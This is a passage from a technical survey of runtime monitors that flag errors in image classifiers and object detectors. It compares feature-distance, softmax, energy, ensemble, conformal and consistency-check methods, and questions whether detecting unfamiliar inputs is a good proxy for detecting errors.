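| Trained network, one scan | 0.686 | 82% |
| Trained network, four scans | 0.704 | 76% |

The confidence score did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector found with high confidence. The nearest-neighbour monitor used activations from three layers and learned only from error-free scans. A network given activations from the same three layers for a single scan reached an AUROC of 0.679, which suggests that training on errors helps. Adding activations from the three earlier scans raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

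These results are still too weak for an alarm that stops a car. At 95% recall, the best monitor rejects three of every four error-free scans, and only 18% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that rejected every scan would be correct 15% of the time. At 50% recall, the best monitor rejects 24% of error-free scans, but still only about 27% of its alarms are correct. The researchers propose the monitor as one signal among several.

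A version trained to predict the detector's errors half a second ahead did about as well as one that checked for errors on the current scan. This may not show that the monitor can anticipate new errors, because the detector is often already missing the objects it will miss half a second later.

### Which layer to read

Cheng's and Henzinger's groups both chose layers near the output because they assumed these layers represent the content of the image. For the laser-scan monitor, however, a late layer alone gave the lowest AUROC, 0.637, compared with 0.661 for an early layer and 0.694 for a middle one. Combining the early and middle layers raised the AUROC to 0.704, but adding the late layer lowered it to 0.692.

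The difference in tasks probably explains this. A classifier's last layers keep what distinguishes one class from another, which helps detect an image that fits no class. A missed pedestrian may appear as only a few laser points, which the network's later layers may have lost. Earlier layers have a finer spatial grid, which suits sparse scans.

Reading several layers avoids having to choose one. But if a monitor accepts an image only when every layer looks normal, each extra layer can add false alarms. In tests on MNIST by Henzinger and colleagues, most of the additional alarms were correct. The extra layers clearly helped when the network had learned only a few digits, but when it had learned many, the last hidden layer was enough by itself. *LFA* (2026) trains an introspection monitor for camera-based detectors to weight each layer. It outperformed single-layer monitors on several driving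 benchmarks.

No settled guidance exists on which layers a monitor should read, so developers have to compare layers on held-out data that include real errors made by their own model, and repeat the comparison if they retrain it.

### What it costs to run

Schotschneider and colleagues warn that reading a network's internal values often requires a lot of computing power. A single layer can produce millions of values per image, and storing or comparing all of them would be slow. The more recent monitors compress the values first. The nearest-neighbour monitor for YOLO adds 0.3 milliseconds and 4 megabytes of memory. The small network in the laser-scan monitor takes 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the five statistics takes less than a millisecond on a powerful graphics card. Neither of the laser-scan monitor's times includes the time to copy the activations out of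 the detector.

At these speeds, computing time is unlikely to prevent a car or aircraft from using such a monitor. Access may be a greater obstacle, because a company that buys a finished network from a supplier may be unable to read its hidden layers.

### Features that fail together with the model

All these monitors share a limitation that no better formula can remove. If two images $x$ and $x'$ produce the same activations at the monitored layer, then any monitor $m$ that reads only that layer must treat them alike:

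$$h(x) = h(x') \;\Rightarrow\; m(h(x)) = m(h(x'))$$

If two images produce the same activations at the monitored layer, the monitor cannot distinguish them, and neither can the network, which computes its answer from those activations. For example, if a stretch of motorway produces the activations of a typical runway, the network reports a runway and the monitor detects nothing unusual. A layer of 40 neurons representing images of millions of pixels must discard most differences between them, and training preserves only those that helped with the training images. Reading an earlier layer helps if the difference is still present there, but earlier activations also vary for many harmless reasons.

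This can cause trouble even when the features do not match exactly. In the brightness experiment described earlier, the monitor that read the classifier's third layer did no better than chance. In the runway study, heavy corruption often weakened the box monitor.

Wu and colleagues found a possible mechanism by mapping which parts of an image produced the strongest activations. Their YOLO model often reported birds in green, tree-filled scenes that contained none, and the vegetation produced the activations behind these reports. The model had probably learned to associate trees with birds because many birds in its training photographs sat in trees. A monitor built from those photographs would have recorded activations from foliage as part of the normal pattern for a bird. After retraining, the model's activations on ordinary images were concentrated more on the objects themselves. Such retraining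 corrects the features that both the model and a refitted monitor use.

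## Monitors that read the model's outputs

A monitor that reads only the model's outputs needs no access to the hidden layers, so a company can add one to a network it bought from a supplier. But the monitor has less information to use. A classifier outputs one score per class, and an object detector outputs a list of boxes with a confidence score for each. The monitor can threshold those scores, run the model several times and compare the answers, put a margin of error around an answer, or check whether the answers make sense together.

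### Confidence scores

The simplest monitor of this kind rejects an image when the largest softmax score, also called the *maximum softmax probability*, falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2017 work made it the usual baseline, and researchers have since proposed other scores to improve on it.

ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

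$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$, the score depends mostly on how close the nearest rival classes come to the winner. ODIN uses temperatures of up to 1,000, at which the largest score is roughly

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max}-\bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit. The score then measures the winner's lead over the average of all classes.

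ODIN also adjusts the image. It calculates how each pixel affects the score, shifts every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that raises the score, and runs the network again. The score tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. This requires a gradient calculation and a second run of the network for every image.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary photographs, ODIN accepted 4.3% of cropped TinyImageNet images, compared with 34.7% for the baseline. Both methods did worse on a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. ODIN accepted 44.3% of resized TinyImageNet images, and the baseline accepted 82.2%. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the pixel shift on 1,000 held-out images from each unfamiliar collection, but a developer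 who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect would not have such images. According to Ferreira and colleagues, Hsu and co-authors later modified the method to work without them.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to the high temperature, which brings the score back towards the raw logits. Other researchers therefore began to threshold the largest logit itself. The *energy score*, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

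$$E(x) = -T\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

usually with $T=1$. A high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. Suppose that a classifier with the classes runway, road and river produces the logits (10, 0, 0) for one image and (3, −7, −7) for another:

| Score | (10, 0, 0) | (3, −7, −7) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score, $T=1$ | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Largest softmax score, $T=1{,}000$ | 0.3356 | 0.3356 |
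| Largest logit | 10 | 3 |
| Energy, $T=1$ | −10.0 | −3.0 |

In both images the logit for "runway" is 10 higher than that of every other class. Softmax depends only on these differences, so the two images get the same softmax scores at any temperature. Their energies differ because energy also depends on the overall level of the logits. At $T=1$, the logarithm of the largest softmax score equals $E(x) + z_{\max}$, and adding the largest logit cancels that level out. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

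Replacing the softmax score with energy reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 51% to 33% across six collections, again with 95% of ordinary photographs accepted. But the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures, and it fell slightly on house numbers.

Ordinary training also does not force the overall level of an image's logits to reflect how familiar the image is, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to lower the energy of the training images. They also retrained the classifier to give high energy to a large collection of miscellaneous photographs, which cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 3.3%. Retraining changes the model, so developers would have to verify it again.

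*ReAct* (2021) instead caps every activation in the second-to-last layer before calculating a score. The limit $c$ can be, for example, the value that 90% of activations on ordinary images stay below. Suppose $c$ is 2 and an unfamiliar image drives one neuron to 30. If that neuron's weight for "runway" is 0.5, it adds 15 to the runway logit without the cap, but only 1 with it. The logits for ordinary images change much less, because most of their activations are already below the limit. The monitor can then apply softmax, energy or another score to the resulting logits.

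None of these scores can flag a wrong answer whose logits look like those of a right answer. They also cannot flag an object that an object detector fails to report, because that object has no score.

### Why a network can be confidently wrong

Training is part of the cause. The usual loss for a classifier is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the softmax score of the correct class. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the loss on that image from 0.010 to 0.001, so training keeps rewarding larger gaps between the logits long after the answer is right. Nothing in this process trains the network to give lower confidence on unfamiliar images.

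The arithmetic of the last layer can also inflate the softmax score. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so stronger features widen the gaps between logits. If the logit for "runway" exceeds the logit for "road" by 2, the score for "runway" is 0.88. An image that activates the same features three times as strongly raises the gap to 6 and the score to 0.998, even if glare on a wet motorway caused the stronger activation. Liu and colleagues note that the softmax score can become arbitrarily high far from the training data. The scores must also sum to 1 across the known classes, so the network cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of them.

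### What calibration repairs

A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 90% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.9. A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's logits by a constant. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a confidence of 0.99 to each of 100 held-out images but gets only 90 of them right. Dividing the logits by about 2.1 lowers its confidence to 0.90, which matches its accuracy on those images.

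The ten wrong answers still have the same score as the 90 right ones. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two images has the higher confidence, so the trade-off between errors caught and false alarms stays the same. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. Calibration is still useful because it gives the threshold a meaning. A designer who wants to reject any output with more than a 5% chance of error can set the threshold at 0.95.

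Even perfect calibration can be worthless for monitoring. If a network is right 95% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.95 to every answer, it is calibrated, but its confidence does not help to find a single error. Forecasters call the missing quality *sharpness*. Valentin and colleagues measure both for their runway network, which predicts a position $\mu$ for each corner coordinate and a likely error $\sigma$. For a true position $y$, training minimises, up to constants,

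$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma$$

The first term penalizes a $\sigma$ that is too small, and the second penalizes one that is too large. For a corner that is 2 pixels off, the sum is lowest at $\sigma = 2$. On held-out images, the predicted errors were typically about 1 pixel, which was only slightly too small. The researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

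Any such correction comes from held-out data and works only on similar data. If fog halves the network's accuracy without lowering its confidence, neither the old temperature nor the extra 20% will compensate.

### Running the model several times

A single confidence score does not show how much the answer depends on chance factors in training. Monte Carlo dropout estimates this by rerunning one network with different neurons switched off. An *ensemble* uses several networks trained separately, for example from different random starting points. In both cases, the monitor measures how much the answers differ.

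Suppose five runs of a model each give "runway" a score of 0.70 for one image, but give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.36 and 0.20 for another. The average is 0.70 for both images, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.35 for the second. The identical scores suggest that the first image itself is ambiguous, perhaps because of blur, while the varied scores suggest that the training data were not enough to determine how to classify an image like the second. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Loquercio and co-authors that estimates the first kind of uncertainty from the sensor's known noise and the second with Monte Carlo dropout, then adds the two.

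Ensembles and dropout both require extra computation. The network of Valentin and colleagues processes 30 to 60 images a second on a consumer laptop. Running five such networks one after another would reduce this to between 6 and 12, and 30 dropout runs would reduce it to one or two. Parallel hardware shortens the delay but adds weight and power consumption. With dropout, the computer can reuse the results from the layers before the first random switch. An ensemble also needs memory for every network, and developers have to train them all.

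Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, while the approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. A related method that needs less computation alters the image instead of the network, for instance by compressing it, and checks whether the network's answer changes. This method also has to run the network several times, and researchers have used it mainly against adversarial attacks.

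All these monitors miss errors on which the runs agree. If five networks are each wrong on 5% of images, and their errors are independent, all five are wrong on about one image in three million. But if they were all trained on the same images, none of which showed snow, and the same images of snowy runways account for two of each network's five percentage points of error, all five are wrong on at least 2% of images.

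Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, compared two runway detectors of different designs, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, and found no clear correlation between how accurately they placed their boxes on the same image. Disagreement between them could therefore reveal a badly placed box. But both detectors were very accurate on these images, so the comparison mostly concerns small misplacements and does not establish that the two would fail on different images in fog.

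### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into a margin with a statistical guarantee, without any assumption about how the model works. Suppose that developers want a detector's box to extend far enough to the left to include the whole runway:

1. They collect labelled images that played no part in training, here nine.
2. For each image, they measure how many pixels the true runway extends beyond the left edge of the predicted box. In order, the results are −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 11. A negative number means that the box had room to spare.
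3. They choose a tolerable failure rate $\alpha$, here 0.2, and calculate $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$.
4. They take the eighth smallest error, 6, and move the left edge of every future box 6 pixels outwards.

The method assumes that the new image is *exchangeable* with the nine calibration images, meaning that every order of the ten was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth smallest calibration error is therefore at least 8 in 10. In general, if $C(x)$ is the range that the method gives for input $x$ and $y$ is the true value,

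$$\Pr\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The probability is an average over possible calibration sets and new images, so it does not guarantee the same coverage for every image or type of image. If one approach in ten takes place at dusk, a system with 90% coverage might cover 96% of runways in daylight and 36% at dusk. An unlucky calibration set can also produce a margin that is too small. With a target of 80%, the true coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points for sets of nine images and 1.3 points for sets of 999.

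Stricter targets need more data. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the nine images above give a margin of 11 pixels, their largest error. At any smaller $\alpha$, nine images are too few to give a finite margin.

### Conformal boxes around runways

Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to all four sides of the runway box. The next stage of the landing system crops the image to that box, so a box that cuts off a corner of the runway can ruin the position estimate. To cover all four sides at once, they divided the tolerable failure rate by four and calculated a separate margin for each side. A tolerable failure rate of one in a thousand would then require at least 3,999 calibration images.

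The need for a margin was plain. By the usual overlap measure, the average precision of the two detectors was 97% and 98%. When a box also had to contain the whole runway, it fell to about 1%, because nearly every box trimmed an edge somewhere. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.3 and tried margins of a fixed number of pixels as well as margins proportional to the size of the box:

| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | Average precision, whole runway required |
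|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 52.7% |

Coverage exceeded the 70% target in every case, probably because dividing $\alpha$ by four is a cautious correction. Still, about a quarter of the enlarged boxes cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing system. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce that share but enlarge the boxes even more, and a loose crop makes the corners harder to place precisely. The margins come from matched pairs of predicted and true boxes, so they do not help when the detector misses the runway altogether.

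A fixed margin is equally wide for clear and doubtful images, so it cannot serve as an alarm either. To build a monitor, developers can scale the margin by an uncertainty estimate for each image and reject images whose scaled margin is too wide. Zouzou and colleagues suggest combining conformal prediction with ensembles in this way. For a classifier, conformal prediction returns a set of possible classes, and the monitor can reject any image whose set contains more than one class.

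The guarantee no longer holds when operating conditions differ from those of the calibration images. If fog doubled all nine errors in the example, the 6-pixel margin would cover six of the nine runways instead of eight. The runway detectors were trained on synthetic images, but the test set used for the conformal experiments contained both synthetic and real ones. Margins calibrated only on synthetic images would not be guaranteed for images from a real camera. Robust versions of the method widen the margins to allow for limited changes, but developers must specify in advance how large a change to cover. An upstream monitor that rejects unfamiliar images could help keep the operating data similar to the calibration data, provided that developers apply the same filter to the calibration images.

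### Does the output fit the scene?

A *consistency check* compares the model's output with something the engineer already knows. For instance, a runway 45 metres wide, seen from 3 kilometres by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, should be about 15 pixels wide. If the model outputs a box 60 pixels wide, either the box or the distance is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Chen and co-authors that learns which box sizes are normal in each part of the image, so nobody has to write a formula for every object.

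The geometric check by Valentin and colleagues uses the runway's exact shape. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the camera's position and orientation have six unknowns. The software finds the position and orientation that fit the corners best, calculates where the real runway corners would appear from there, and measures the remaining differences. It squares each difference, divides it by the square of the network's predicted error, and adds up the results. If the predicted errors are realistic, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with $8-6=2$ degrees of freedom. A limit of 9.2 then rejects 1% of correct sets of corners.

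In the test, the researchers moved the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place in every validation image, to imitate a mistake the network sometimes makes. The totals for these images were clearly separate from the totals for the network's normal predictions. But this is only one type of fault, and the check misses a large class of others because the software uses six of the eight dimensions to fit the camera, leaving only two to expose an error. If the network shifts all four corners sideways by the same amount, the result looks almost exactly like a correct image from a camera that has turned slightly, so the check accepts it.

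The check also depends on the predicted errors. If they are too small, it raises constant false alarms, and if they are too large, it misses faults. Valentin and colleagues recommend favouring larger predicted errors to keep the check sensitive, but by their own formula, larger errors make it less sensitive.

### Does the output fit the previous frames and the other sensors?

Because real objects do not vanish for a tenth of a second, a monitor by Kang and co-authors, which Ferreira and colleagues also describe, checks for detected objects that flicker in and out of view. The monitor by Chen and co-authors also checks for labels that change from one frame to the next. On a production line, where objects move in a regular cycle, Guerin and co-authors predicted where each object should be at a given moment and discarded detections elsewhere. Harper and co-authors turned clauses of the official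 highway code into logical conditions for an automated vehicle.

Checks over time add some delay. If a landing system must detect a runway in at least eight of the last ten frames, and the camera takes ten frames a second, the system cannot confirm a new runway for most of a second.

They also fail to flag any error that persists from frame to frame. If a detector mistakes a straight road for a runway in every frame, the box moves smoothly as the aircraft approaches. If a detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, it draws no box, so the monitor has no change to detect. Kaakai and Raffi regard persistent errors as the greater danger.

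Another sensor can expose some of these errors, as in the laser-scan check by Zhou and co-authors described earlier. Ramanagopal and co-authors ran an object detector on images from two cameras and treated an object that appeared in only one set of results as a possible miss in the other. A weaker check is possible with a single camera. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Klingner and co-authors for a network that estimates both distance and object type. To detect adversarial attacks, it checks whether the edges in the two outputs match those in the image.

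Two cameras that feed the same detector share its blind spots, so the detector may well miss an odd object in both images if the views are similar. Fog can degrade a camera and a laser scanner together. A laser scan also cannot determine what a scene means, so it would not reveal that the flat strip ahead is a road instead of a runway.

Engineers can explain these checks to a certification authority more easily than an energy score, because a failed check shows what is wrong with the output. Dario and colleagues point out that the checks are specific to the application, so engineers have to redesign them for each new task.

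### Temporal rules over learned representations

*Temporal logic* is a notation for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A rule for a robot arm might require the gripper to hold an object until the object is over the box. A conventional monitor evaluates these rules on measured quantities such as distance or force. A camera image does not directly measure whether the gripper is holding the object, so engineers would normally need an extra detector for each condition in a rule.

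Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, define the conditions by example instead. An engineer supplies reference images of the situation, and an encoder converts them into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. The condition holds when the current image's embedding is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of at least one reference embedding.

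Suppose the rule is that the object must always remain ungrasped, and the limit on the distance to the reference images is 0.409. In one sequence of four frames, the distances were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth exceeds the limit, so the monitor reports a violation in that frame, when the gripper closes on the object. The margin between the distance and the limit also indicates how close the robot is to breaking the rule in each frame.

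On 100 simulated drives of a small car, the monitor had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) between 0.80 and 0.85 on rules about reaching or avoiding places, and it judged the order of two destinations correctly every time. Choosing $\varepsilon$ by conformal prediction rather than to maximize F1 raised recall on one rule from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

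On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the monitor's average F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the better of two rival embedding monitors. It scored only 0.59 on one of these tasks, sorting coloured blocks. On recordings of real robots, the monitor scored 0.81 and a small vision-language model from 2024, Qwen2-VL-2B, scored 0.39. The monitor identified the order of the steps in four of five recordings and failed on the one in which different steps produced similar embeddings. The main weakness of the approach is that no choice of $\varepsilon$ can separate two situations if the encoder does not.

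The encoder may be part of the monitored model or a separate network, so only some of these monitors are OMS monitors under the 2026 framework. Their alarms are also about the robot's behaviour, and a robot can break a rule even when its perception is correct.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) keeps physical quantities in the monitor's rules and trains a network to estimate them from images. For each rule, the monitor calculates a safety margin that is negative when the system breaks the rule. For the rule "always at least 2 metres clear over the last five frames", the margin is the smallest clearance in those frames minus 2 metres. Conformal prediction supplies a lower bound on the margin, and the monitor certifies the moment as safe if that bound is not negative.

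The order of these steps affects how often the monitor can certify that the rule holds. One version estimates the current quantities, adds the conformal allowance, and then combines the frames. Its allowance has to cover the worst error in any frame, so it grows with the number of frames the rule covers. The other version estimates the result for the whole period directly and then adds the allowance. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, a rule covering 17 frames held at essentially every moment. The first version needed an allowance of 2.25 and certified 60% of moments, while the second needed 0.56 and certified 87%.

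The researchers also tested both versions on traffic recorded by Waymo, using small overhead drawings of each scene instead of camera images. The table gives the second version's results on four rules, each covering five frames, or half a second. The guarantee was 90%, either for one random moment in each recording or for all moments of a recording at once.

| How often the rule really held | Certified safe, random-moment guarantee | Unsafe moments wrongly certified | Certified safe, whole-recording guarantee |
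|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.9% | None to certify | 64.1% |
| 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

The second row shows that a guarantee can hold on average while the monitor misses many unsafe moments. The lower bound was valid at more than 90% of moments, as promised, yet the monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe. Unsafe moments made up only 4% of the total, so even many mistakes about them hardly affect the average. The third rule, with its whole-recording guarantee, removed all false certifications in this test, but the monitor then certified only 4.3% of moments, although 62% were safe. Both guarantees assume that new recordings are exchangeable with the calibration recordings, and here the researchers drew the two sets at random from the same collection.

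## How far unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs coincide

A monitor that rejects unfamiliar images improves safety only if the model tends to fail on those images. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers adopted out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a proxy for error detection because they believed a network's knowledge is equivalent to the information in its training data. They consider it a poor proxy because the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is vague, and because models handle many unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on some familiar ones.

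### Brightness without a natural cut-off

In the earlier brightness example, the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.937 to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 as brightness doubled, tripled and quadrupled. There is no natural cut-off, so whoever builds a test set has to choose one.

The choice changes what a monitor appears to achieve. Suppose a test contains 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 brightened ones, and a perfect OOD monitor rejects all the brightened ones and accepts all the originals. The accuracies above then give these results:

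| Brightness | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 196 | 63 | 76% | 804 |
| Tripled | 448 | 63 | 88% | 552 |
| Quadrupled | 621 | 63 | 91% | 379 |

The 63 missed errors are the classifier's mistakes on the original photographs, and no improvement in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection would catch them. At double brightness, four out of five rejected outputs are correct.

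Guérin and colleagues consider two ways to make the boundary less arbitrary. The first is that of Wang and co-authors, who asked two people to label images as unfamiliar and kept only those on which both agreed. But images that are hard for people are not necessarily hard for a network, and this method leaves out the doubtful cases. The second is to call a set of images out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 75%, the images with doubled brightness are in-distribution and those with tripled brightness are not. This definition is clear, but it depends on the model. It also applies only to sets, so it could reveal that a model is getting worse over time, but a monitor could not use it to judge a single image.

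### A perfect detector that misses errors

The researchers tested the proxy on classifiers for three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar or altered images. Three sets contained new classes from other public collections. Three contained the collection's own test images with the brightness tripled, the focus blurred or the pixels enlarged. The other three contained adversarial images made with the standard attacks FGSM, DeepFool and PGD. The researchers tested all 27 pairings with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, for a total of 54 scenarios.

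One study simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector by using the known source of each image. Across the 18 scenarios with new classes, the detector's median recall of the classifiers' errors was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

New classes are the most favourable case for using unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, because the classifier is always wrong about them. The share of errors that an OOD detector catches still depends on how common new classes are. If a classifier misreads 6.3% of ordinary images, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors when half of all images show new classes, but only 14% when one in a hundred does, because most errors then occur on ordinary images. Testing on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images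 can therefore greatly overestimate the share of errors the detector would catch in operation.

### Rankings that change with the target

An imperfect proxy could still be useful if it identified the best monitor. To check this, Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios. Two used the network's features, one with boxes and the other with the Mahalanobis distance. The other four used the largest softmax score or the energy score, each with and without ReAct's cap on activations. For each pair of monitors, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one scored consistently higher than the other.

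The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for model errors, but not for unfamiliar images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see for model errors. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar images could therefore pick one that is worse at catching errors.

This experiment is less conclusive than the one with the perfect detector. The 54 scenarios reuse three ordinary test sets and six trained networks, so they are not independent, and the significance tests may overstate the certainty of some differences. The researchers also gave each monitor the threshold with the best F1 score, except the box monitor, which has no threshold to adjust. Its high recall may therefore partly reflect where its fixed boundary happens to lie.

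### Benchmarks that score errors under many shifts

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reaches a similar conclusion with a larger benchmark, FD-Shifts. The paper points out that the usual OOD test rewards a monitor for accepting every ordinary image, including those the classifier gets wrong. FD-Shifts instead scores monitors against the classifier's errors, on six datasets and with both convolutional networks and vision transformers. The test images included ordinary and corrupted images, new classes, and unseen varieties of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from the training data.

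The table gives some of the results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100. Each figure is the area under the risk–coverage curve, the average error rate among accepted images. For the second row, the researchers trained the classifier on broader categories and held back one class from each.

| Test images | Largest softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
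| Unseen varieties of known categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The test sets differ in their share of unfamiliar images, so only figures in the same row can be compared. The Mahalanobis distance does better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse everywhere else. Across the whole benchmark, softmax scores were best or close to best on ordinary images and on every kind of shift except new classes. Methods from OOD research did best on new classes very different from the training data.

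The tests with new classes were also easier for OOD methods than real operation would be. To focus on the new classes, the researchers removed the ordinary images that the classifier had misclassified, and even a perfect OOD detector would miss those errors.

They also found that some earlier comparisons may have underrated softmax, because computers often round very high softmax scores to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. On CIFAR-10, calculating the scores with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers raised a vision transformer's AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9%.

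A monitor can also use one score for unfamiliar inputs and another for errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept an output only if both scores pass their thresholds. On an ImageNet classifier, they measured the average error rate among accepted images, counting every accepted unfamiliar image as an error. Using the Mahalanobis distance alongside the softmax score reduced this rate from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar images were very different from ImageNet, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were similar.

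Two scores can never do worse than one on this measure, because the researchers choose the best pair of thresholds using the test labels and can always set one threshold to accept everything. They therefore ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images and then applying them to CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The pair still did better, but only slightly, with an F1 score of 26.0% compared with 24.9% for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the test images themselves, the pair would have reached 31.9%, so the choice of thresholds affected the result more than adding the second score did.

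All the unfamiliar images in this benchmark show new classes. None are foggy or brightened images that the classifier might still label correctly, so the benchmark results can't be used to decide whether a monitor should reject such images.

### What feature distances add to confidence

In two studies from late 2026, researchers tested whether unusual features reveal errors that the softmax score misses. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 that misclassified 708 of 10,000 ordinary test images. The distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.822. This is much better than chance, so unusual features and errors tend to occur together even on ordinary images. However, the softmax score detected the errors better, with an AUROC of 0.923.

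Combining the distance with softmax confidence and entropy, a measure of how widely the softmax scores are spread, gave 0.881, worse than confidence alone. Gogulapati fitted the combining formula on 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and fitted it to predict the probability of an error rather than to rank the images. The study used one training run and a deliberately simple distance, so a better design might give a better result.

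Shin and Kim (2026) offer an explanation and a better design in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They studied networks that classify ImageNet photographs, including versions of DINOv2. For any given image, changing the features slightly in most directions barely affects the largest softmax score. This is true of 767 independent directions in one vision transformer with 768 features, so the features could in principle contain a lot of information about errors that the score misses.

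However, most feature distances largely repeat what softmax already measures, which is how clearly the image belongs to one class. Comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all training images improved a feature detector's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when researchers used the detector alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

The CANARY monitor removes the 512 main directions of variation from the features. In what remains, it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the softmax score using a weight tuned on ordinary images. The combined score matched or improved on softmax alone in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images, on a measure based on the risk–coverage curve. The gains were largest on natural shifts, such as unusual photographs of known objects.

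Combining softmax confidence with a score for unusual features often improves error detection only slightly. For two versions of the same vision transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points, with the larger gain for the version whose softmax scores were less reliable. The combination is unlikely to do much harm, though, because tuning can give nearly all the weight to softmax. These results suggest that unusual features can help catch errors, but that for image classifiers they work better as a supplement to confidence than as a replacement.

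This may not hold for other tasks. In the laser-scan experiment by Yatbaz and colleagues, a feature distance was a better indicator of missed road users than the detector's confidence.

### Detectors that answer another question

Guérin and colleagues question whether recognising unfamiliar inputs is the right goal. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that methods based on a classifier's features or outputs cannot reliably recognise such inputs. Feature-based methods measure whether the features are unusual, and output-based methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution.

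One classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Across 14 ImageNet models, output-based scores with thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

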